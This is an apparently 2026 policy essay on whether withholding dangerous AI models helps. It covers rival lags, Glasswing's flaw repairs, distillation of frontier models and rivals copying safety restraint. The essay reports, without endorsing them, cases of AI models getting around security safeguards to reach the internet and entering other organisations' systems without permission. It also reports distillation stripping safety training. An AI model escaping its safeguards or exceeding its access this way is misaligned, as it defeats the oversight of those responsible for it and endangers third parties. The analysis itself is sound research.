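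Anthropic agreed, in describing the programme's expansion, that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws. It wrote that many partners used Mythos Preview to write the repairs and to check new software before release. In October it began offering maintainers a scanner they can run on request. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the work of checking onto the people Glasswing was supposed to help.

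VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which it takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start would also leave few flaws for attackers to exploit, so the number is consistent with both explanations. We could interpret it better if we knew how many of the 442 flaws attackers could have found on their own.

Repairs also protect people only once they install them. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built one-click attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Published fixes were less useful to attackers before an open-weight model could do this cheaply. A repair finished in July was therefore safer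 than the same repair finished in October, a benefit of the head start that is missed if we only count fixes.

About two months after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, there was a burst of critical software flaws, including some in the platform GitLab, that some called Black October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. The timing fits the theory that the end of the head start made things worse, but defenders searching with better tools can also produce a flood of disclosures. Lambert reads reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign of "the system working".

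Glasswing's publicity may have done as much as its repairs. AISI says April's jump prompted international warnings. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told organisations to prepare. GPT-5.5 might have prompted the same warnings by itself a few weeks later.

### What the measured lags imply

In the bleakest case of the earlier formula, where a rival's release is certain and all misuse switches, the share of harm averted is the lag divided by the period. The measured lags give these results:

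| Lag | Over one year | Over two years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Fable 5.1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights) | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| 143 days (Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3's weights) | 39% | 20% | 8% |
| 6.5 months (Epoch AI's hacking figure) | 54% | 27% | 11% |

Using the longest lag instead of the shortest triples the share of the period that the lag covers. Measuring over one year instead of five multiplies that share by five. The choice of period, which most people leave unstated, therefore matters more than whether open-weight models are two months behind or seven.

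The period over which harm is counted matters less if some misusers don't switch to the rival's model. With a 90% chance of a rival release and 80% of misuse switching, as in the earlier example, restricting a model averts 56% of the harm over one year and 34% over five if the rival lags by 143 days. Most of the five-year figure comes from the assumptions about rivals and switching rather than the lag.

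For hacking, it makes sense to compare a head start with the time defenders need to fix the flaws, which can be roughly estimated from the ledger. Maintainers would need a little over five years at the pace implied by the 629 fixes confirmed by the end of November, or about 14 years judging by the 217 flaws marked fixed by 2 November. If the danger falls steadily as they work, as in the earlier example about defences, a five-month head start averts about 15% of the harm at the faster pace and 6% at the slower one.

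If a large company could repair its own products within eight months, though, the same head start would avert 86% of the harm there. Such companies do seem able to move faster than volunteers. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, although Mythos Preview may not have found all of them. So Glasswing may have protected the partners' customers fairly well but the users of neglected free software hardly at all. The public record mainly covers the users of free software.

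Both paces could change. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for the more serious flaws in January 2027. This should push maintainers to repair them faster, or at least warn users of software that nobody has time to repair.

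## How much of rivals' capability is copied from the leader

Rivals can train their models on answers they collect from the leader's model. If they do, a developer that releases a dangerous model helps to build the competing model that it later cites as the reason for releasing. The argument that holding a model back changes little depends on the rival's model existing without that help. The measured lags between leaders and rivals don't rule out such copying, since most of them are for rivals that could use the leaders' models while building their own.

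Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger ones (Toner, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, April 2026). The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of that competitor's terms of use.

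### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer first gathers prompts like those it wants the student model to handle, such as programming tasks or physics problems. It sends them to the teacher model and saves the answers, along with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning if available. It then discards the bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the good ones, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

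During this training, the student sees a prompt, x, and the teacher's answer up to some point, and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The training adjusts the student's parameters to make this sum, the loss, as small as possible:

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position t, and p is the probability the student gave it. A token the student gave a 20% chance adds 1.61 to the loss, and raising that chance to 60% through training reduces the amount to 0.51. After training on billions of tokens, the student writes much like the teacher.

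Three Google researchers described a richer method in 2015, in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. If the teacher assigned 70% to "boron" and 25% to "carbon", the student also learns that carbon was a plausible alternative. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that rivals can't do this with a closed model. Paying customers don't see the necessary probabilities, so rivals have to work from the text alone.

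A teacher model can also help developers without supplying answers to copy. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes developers using a stronger model to remove errors from their training data or to grade their own model's attempts at a problem.

### What students pick up and what they miss

Three years ago, there was good reason to think this kind of copying was mostly superficial. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers sounded like ChatGPT but became little more capable. Increasing the training data from 25 million to 150 million tokens barely improved a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on tests of knowledge, programming and school mathematics.

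Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, changed this. Their outputs can show a student how to solve a problem as well as what a good answer looks like. The clearest figures come from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a test of difficult science questions (GPQA):

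| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation copies some abilities better than others. The 7-billion-parameter student reaches 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 69% of its teacher's score on GPQA. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general, and notes that OpenAI's small "mini" models often struggle to recall facts. Distillation may therefore be less effective at copying dangerous abilities that depend on broad specialist knowledge than at copying hacking ability, which relies heavily on programming.

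### Why safeguards don't automatically come along

A student model trained on a million of its teacher's programming answers may have no examples of the teacher refusing a request. It also can't copy safeguards that aren't in the teacher's answers, such as a filter that scans conversations from outside the model or staff who ban suspicious accounts.

Distillation can even damage safety training that the student already had. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a general model (the student) on answers from a medical model (the teacher), then gave it 50 harmful medical prompts. An automated judge rated 86% of the student's outputs unsafe, compared with 46% before the training. This change is more useful than a comparison with the teacher, because the teacher's 66% unsafe rating is hard to reconcile with the paper's other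 result that it failed to refuse only 14% of the time.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found similar damage in several model families, although the training tasks were harmless. In *DART* (2026), a student gained its teacher's reasoning ability but not the constraints that kept the teacher's answers safe. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that even students trained on stronger models' reasoning about safety could keep some unsafe behaviour from before that training.

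Some hidden traits do pass from a teacher model to its student. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on a 2025 finding that this can happen even when the training data is unrelated to the trait. But researchers had deliberately altered the teachers' behaviour in that work, so it is weak evidence that a normal teacher's caution would pass to its student.

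The medical experiment used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody has published a comparable before-and-after test of a leading Chinese model. A company that distils a rival's model can also add its own safety training, so if it releases a poorly guarded model, that is partly its choice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is therefore right to warn that copying can reproduce abilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures.

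### What Anthropic and the US government have reported

The first detailed figures came from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced some of the activity to specific researchers at DeepSeek and to senior staff at Moonshot.

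In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against operators connected to Alibaba. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, brings the figures together:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was trying to copy, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
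| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning and long tasks |

The activity that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba ran from 22 April to 5 June and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. SCSP cautions that all these numbers are the provider's own allegations, which nobody outside the company has verified.

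Anthropic caught MiniMax copying Claude while MiniMax was still training its own model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours. This is the best public evidence that a new release gives rivals something they can't get from older models. If earlier versions of Claude had been just as useful, MiniMax would have had little reason to switch so quickly.

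The US government made the strongest claims. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse six companies (the four in the table plus StepFun and Z.ai) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the "core" of these companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement".

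The agencies infer this partly from the scale and sophistication of the copying, which shows that the companies wanted the data but doesn't show how much it improved their models. Some details also look doubtful. The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than six months after R1. DeepSeek kept updating V3, which may explain the entry, but the list doesn't show which of the copied models contributed to R1 and which to V3.

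### How China has replied

China's Foreign Ministry rejected the US advisory on distillation, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports a more detailed response from the Commerce Ministry. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson said China would retaliate if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. The advisory came out shortly before planned talks between the two governments, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

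Beijing had already turned the accusation around in July, claiming that American companies were training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). One American company, Thinking Machines, did use data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot had published Kimi for others to use, whereas Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. China's reply is a reasonable defence of distillation as a technique, but it doesn't address the charge of using fraudulent accounts.

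The accused companies have said less. SCSP mentions a denial by Alibaba, but it concerned a separate allegation about supplying chips.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained it on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to collect and use the data. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the agencies' claims, and that some credited Kimi's own technical innovations. Lambert (natolambert), in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, concluded from the timing that Kimi K3 probably wasn't trained on Fable 5's outputs. The agencies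 may have intelligence they can't publish. On the public evidence, Lambert's view is more plausible, though Moonshot could have used data from older Claude models.

### How much distillation helps

Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is at least a thousand times the largest data set in the 2023 study of ChatGPT's imitators. He thought the data could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. For comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, came to about 20 billion tokens.

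He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but this is uncertain. At the same number of tokens per exchange, they would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI thinks about 4 billion is enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. But DeepSeek's exchanges may have been much shorter, and Anthropic hasn't published their length.

The main reason to doubt that distillation explains most of China's progress is that supervised fine-tuning is only one stage of training. The best models also go through a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so a company can't replace this stage with a rival's answers.

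Distillation can still make reinforcement learning easier to start. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. In 16 attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once, so there is rarely a correct solution to reward. If training on a few thousand of the teacher's solutions raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that companies can manage without copying the leader's models. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any example solutions, although this was less efficient. The researcher thinks the harder problems are building varied practice tasks and checkers that the model can't fool, which each company has to solve for itself. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write example solutions, as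 American companies do, but they copy models because it is cheaper.

Toner takes a position between this and the agencies'. She told the Senate that there was strong evidence of copying, but that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely. CNAS puts more weight on distillation, reasoning that companies in such a competitive market would hardly spend so much on it if it weren't helping. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much.

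Epoch AI offers the closest thing to an estimate. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI guesses that distillation could make a tenfold gap "several times" smaller without closing it. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy. One of its examples is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of several reasons.

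Benchmark trends can't show how much of the Chinese models' capability is copied. SCSP's chart, based on Epoch AI's general index, shows these models about 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. The gap grew during 2025 while the alleged copying continued, but it might have grown more without the copying. CNAS explains that a proper test would mean training a Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

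### The lag if the leader withholds its model

A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long rivals would take to match it without learning from it, but most published figures show how long rivals take to match models they can use. The difference between the two is the time rivals save by copying.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a similar point about a national slowdown. They want to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, and they separate what Chinese companies can do with their own talent, data and computing from what they get from the United States. They single out distillation because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to reduce.

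In the earlier example, a rival has a 90% chance of releasing a comparable model within two years, and 80% of misuse then switches to it. With a four-month lag, withholding averts 40% of the harm. The next table shows what happens if copying accounts for part of the rival's speed, so that withholding lengthens the lag.

| Lag if the leader withholds | Harm averted in that example | Harm averted if a rival's release is certain and all misuse switches |
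|---|---|---|
| 4 months (copying saves no time) | 40% | 17% |
| 5 months | 43% | 21% |
| 6 months | 46% | 25% |
| 8 months (copying halves the time) | 52% | 33% |

The effect is proportionally largest in the bleakest case, where the lag is the only reason to hold back and doubling the lag doubles the harm averted. The gain is also large if defenders use the time well. In the earlier example, where defences take two years to complete, a four-month lag averts 31% of the harm and an eight-month lag averts 56%.

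Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, but it listed a crackdown on distillation as only one cause, along with export controls and chip problems.

Withholding a model can also avert more harm than releasing it with good filters. Suppose the leader's filters stop every misuser but let a rival collect ordinary programming answers. The rival then has its unguarded model after four months, and the leader averts 40% of the harm. If the leader instead withholds the model and the rival needs eight months, the leader averts 52%. A filter against weapons questions helps prevent misuse of the leader's own model, but a rival can still use the answers to train a generally capable model, because most of the answers it needs are harmless.

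Distillation also creates a problem for marginal-risk clauses. Suppose OpenAI lowered its safeguards because of a rival model that had no safeguards and was trained largely on ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI would be citing a danger it had helped create as a reason to increase that danger. None of the four conditions in its clause requires it to consider where the rival's abilities came from.

### What withholding can't prevent

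Rivals can copy from any leading developer, so when one company withholds a model, it removes only one source. According to the US agencies, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview, Z.ai was distilling billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made a similar jump in hacking ability. If that data helped make Z.ai's GLM-5.3 good at hacking, withholding Mythos Preview couldn't have prevented it.

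Copied abilities can also spread from one rival to another. CNAS notes that once a Chinese company has distilled an American model, other Chinese companies can freely learn from the result. So withholding the leader's newest model will slow rivals less than cutting them off from every American model would.

The newest model may not be the teacher that rivals most want. Lambert reports that open projects have had trouble using the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, less obvious model often works better, though the MiniMax episode suggests otherwise for programming. A company that withholds its best model may also use it privately to train a smaller one for sale. Rivals can then train their own models on the smaller model's outputs and gain some of the capability the company was withholding.

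Rivals can pick up a leader's ideas without copying its model's outputs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months, with little public information. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after one had shown it was possible. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning, so the spread of ideas may not fully explain how quickly reasoning models followed o1. Still, rivals can learn from an announcement alone that a dangerous model is possible.

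People can steal confidential information as well as a model's answers. Toner told senators that a hacker had taken technical details from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and that a court had convicted a man in January 2026 of taking confidential files while working at Google. Someone who stole a model's weights would not need to distil it, and withholding a model from customers does not protect its weights.

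A developer that gives a dangerous model only to approved users faces a smaller version of the same problem. Anthropic found that the fraudulent accounts most often came through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, which are meant for people with good reasons for wanting access. But copying takes a lot of use. Epoch AI thinks it would take 4 billion tokens to distil DeepSeek-R1, which is between 160,000 and 400,000 exchanges of the length Lambert assumed. That much use would be easy to notice among a few dozen well-known partners, but much harder to notice among thousands of approved researchers.

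### Defences and what they cost ordinary users

Developers can make copying harder by hiding their models' reasoning. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning to users. Hiding the reasoning keeps some of the most valuable training material from rivals, but it also makes it harder for customers to see where an answer went wrong, and some researchers lose data they had been using.

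Companies can also look for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every common method of distillation also has innocent uses, which makes false alarms likely. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a company copying the model, and a detector catches 90% of such accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Among a million accounts, it flags 900 that are copying the model and 9,990 that aren't, so about 92% of flagged accounts are innocent.

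An honest customer who is blocked by mistake at least knows to complain. But the US agencies recommend altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful to them. An honest customer flagged by mistake would then get subtly worse answers without knowing it, which could be serious for someone using the model to check medical data or repair a security flaw. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that won't degrade its service for legitimate customers, but that depends on telling those customers apart from distillers.

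Stricter identity checks have fewer hidden effects. Anthropic has tightened them for the three programmes where it found the most abuse. The burden will fall mainly on students, independent security researchers and small companies, who have less paperwork to show than a bank.

Companies could catch more copying with fewer mistakes if they shared information, because each sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic already shares some technical signs of distillation with other developers. CNAS says that uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law slows such sharing, and wants the government to confirm that companies may share these signs if they leave out what customers wrote. This is a much smaller request than permission for a joint pause. Toner also favours sharing information, partly because it helps against other kinds of misuse, and she warns against focusing so much on distillation that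 companies neglect theft.

Interconnects' *The distillation panic* warns that hasty laws could make distillation, a standard research method, look like a crime. Academics and small developers depend on it, and many now use Chinese open-weight models as teachers because American companies prohibit using theirs this way. A broad ban could therefore hurt American researchers more than the Chinese companies it targets, which already ignore the rules.

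Only closing a model to outside developers would come close to stopping the copying, and Lambert doubts that any leading company would give up that business. Withholding one dangerous model is a narrower step that prevents rivals from training on its outputs. Customers keep access to the company's other products, and the company doesn't have to guess which customers are honest.

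## Whether rivals follow a developer that goes first

Restraint by one developer does more good if its rivals also hold back. In the earlier two-year example, holding a dangerous model back averted 40% of the harm if rivals carried on and 60% if some of them followed. Nobody has measured how much one developer's restraint influences its rivals, but there have been several chances to observe it since 2023.

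Companies have often adopted a precaution soon after a rival did, once within hours. They have mostly copied precautions that required little sacrifice, usually when accidents or governments were also pressing every company to adopt them. No developer has publicly said that it paused because a rival had.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own about three months later. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in February 2025. By the end of 2025, twelve or thirteen organisations had one, depending on the count.

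This is the usual example of a race to the top, and OpenAI's part in it fits fairly well, since OpenAI moved quickly and no law required it to. But METR had proposed the idea that year for any developer to use, so OpenAI might have written something similar without Anthropic's example.

Governments did more than Anthropic to bring about the later frameworks. Companies at the Seoul summit had promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and three of the largest published theirs that month. Anthropic may still deserve some credit, since governments could ask for frameworks more easily once a few existed. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies joined the original sixteen in making the promise, but there were only twelve frameworks, so at least eight companies had not kept it.

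Since California made frameworks compulsory for large developers in September 2025, a new one says little about whether companies follow each other.

### What the copies left out

Rivals can easily follow a developer in publishing a safety framework, but the commitments inside it may be harder to copy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that took the best version of each commitment from its competitors would have scored 54%. If companies routinely copied each other's best practices, the median would be much closer to 54%.

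The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Some of these commitments should be among the easiest to copy, such as appointing a senior executive to take charge of risk, which needs no scientific breakthrough. Yet only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Three other companies mentioned something close to it, and the remaining eight scored zero. The scores are based on what companies wrote down, so some may have had such an executive without saying so.

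Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. California's law may encourage weaker commitments, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises.

Companies also adopt each other's exceptions. Anthropic added its marginal-risk clause in October 2024, and by April 2025 Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had all brought rivals' models or behaviour into their frameworks in some form. That took six months, whereas the six companies, including Anthropic, had taken 17 months to publish their frameworks. There are other possible explanations, since METR had suggested an exception for careless competitors in 2023 and researchers had made the idea of marginal risk familiar by early 2024.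 But if Anthropic is responsible for the spread of frameworks because it went first, the same reasoning makes it responsible for the spread of the clause.

Companies don't always follow when a rival weakens its commitments. Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI had not rewritten its own framework, although GovAI had feared that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to do the same.

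### Biology filters and restricted hacking models

In May 2025, Anthropic added filters to Claude Opus 4 to block help with biological weapons, without proof that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent.

OpenAI was already heading toward a decision like Anthropic's. It had warned earlier in the year that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats, and the framework it published in April required safeguards for any model that could. OpenAI would probably have added filters that summer whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic's example may have made it easier for OpenAI to act without proof, since anyone there who argued for caution could point to a competitor that had acted without it and was still selling its model.

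It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI followed Anthropic in restricting models that can hack. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI limited who could use its most capable hacking models, and in September it gave only a small group access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities. But OpenAI had begun treating a model as High for cybersecurity in February, two months before Mythos Preview, and its own rules required safeguards at that level.

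Z.ai is a more interesting case because it normally lets anyone download its models. It gave GLM-5.3 to security partners first, as Anthropic had done on a larger scale with Project Glasswing. If Z.ai was following Anthropic, then Anthropic's example lengthened the defenders' head start by about two weeks. But security researchers were privately warning software makers about flaws long before Glasswing, and Z.ai may have been following that custom instead.

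In both areas, the companies that restricted their models already had some reason to. The evidence suggests that a developer's example can influence how and when other companies act, but it doesn't show that it can persuade a company that had no intention of acting.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

The strongest evidence of imitation comes from September 2026. On Saturday the 12th, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators employee-like access, and four other technology executives publicly backed the idea that weekend. Elon Musk of xAI posted on X about an hour after Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI after two and a half hours, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind after nine, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft the next day. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, links to their posts,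 and the number in each link encodes the time of posting.

Accidents and political pressure could explain why all five liked the idea, but not why they endorsed it on the same weekend. Unless they had arranged the timing, the other four were responding to Amodei.

A post costs nothing, so it matters more what the companies did next.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman says OpenAI will do the same |
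| 18 September | Anthropic announces its first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 15 October | Anthropic says it has started giving a METR team employee-like access |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors |

The accord's six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. This is less than Anthropic had promised, because a company could presumably satisfy the third layer with an auditor who visits occasionally and sees only selected documents.

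Anthropic's example may have helped get outside evaluators into the text, but there are other likely causes. Under the accord, companies should make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this provision to a series of accidents at three signatories. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also presents the accord as Washington's response to safety failures. The four layers also resemble the way large companies already audit their finances, so officials didn't need Anthropic to suggest them.

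Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated the work as finished. The disagreement matters because a company can replace its own stronger promise with a weak common standard. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI.

OpenAI chose four respected assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to keep its commitments under the accord and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz suspects the company is retreating to the weaker standard, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something better.

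The terms support some of that suspicion. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unflattering, and Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its role look more like consultancy than oversight.

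Anthropic's arrangement has weaknesses too. In November, Anthropic's redactions left METR free to share its overall conclusions about risk, but not most of the best evidence for them. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, whereas the open letter says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions.

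Anthropic's rivals endorsed its idea almost at once, and the one whose follow-up is best documented took two months to begin a more limited version. Anthropic still influenced its rivals, but only to do something fairly affordable. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That is about $200 million a year each, far less than a leading developer spends on computing. Rivals could also expect to benefit, because an outside evaluator can reassure customers and politicians.

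### OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay

Slowing down is a bigger sacrifice, and rivals have been less willing to copy it. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Around the same time, Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that superintelligent AI should reach as many people as possible. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) describes the essay as making nearly the opposite case to OpenAI's. It probably wasn't a reply, since Zuckerberg had presumably started writing it before OpenAI's disclosure, but it gives no sign that Meta felt any pressure to match the pause.

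OpenAI's pause was a poor test of whether rivals copy a developer's restraint, because the company was responding to the attack on Hugging Face and to signs that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. A rival could reasonably think that OpenAI was solving its own problem and that nobody else needed to stop. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell a pause for safety from one that hides a training run that had gone badly. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some online commenters doubted OpenAI's explanation and suspected that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for such runs.

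The pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI, which makes it a little more convincing. The company's revenue had reached $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic. However, Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect only later ones, so customers would hardly have noticed it.

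OpenAI stopped again in September, this time because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Google didn't visibly slow down. On 18 November it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The timing is only weak evidence that Google was taking advantage of a rival's trouble, because companies prepare major releases over months and Google would probably have released most of these models anyway. Releases also reflect how fast a company trained in the past, so Google could have slowed its current training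 without anyone outside noticing.

Anthropic's delay is a better test because no accident forced it. The company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January but didn't announce this until 30 November, so for most of that month its rivals had no public example to follow.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay the same day. According to Lotz, they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They echoed Amodei's concerns but did not propose a matching delay. Rivals have had only a few days to respond, so their silence is weak evidence of whether they will follow.

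It is also possible that Anthropic was the follower. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post about the delay, one commenter estimates that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by roughly as long that autumn. If so, Anthropic could stop for six weeks without losing much ground to its closest rival. OpenAI's pauses would then have made it easier for Anthropic to pause, even if nobody at Anthropic thought of them as an example. Anthropic could also afford the delay better than most companies. It had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days before announcing the delay, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

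Another commenter wonders whether there was much of a delay, since Anthropic might have just finished the main training of other models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. An independent evaluator inside the company could probably check by comparing the training schedule before and after the decision, and rivals would have more reason to match a delay that the evaluator had confirmed.

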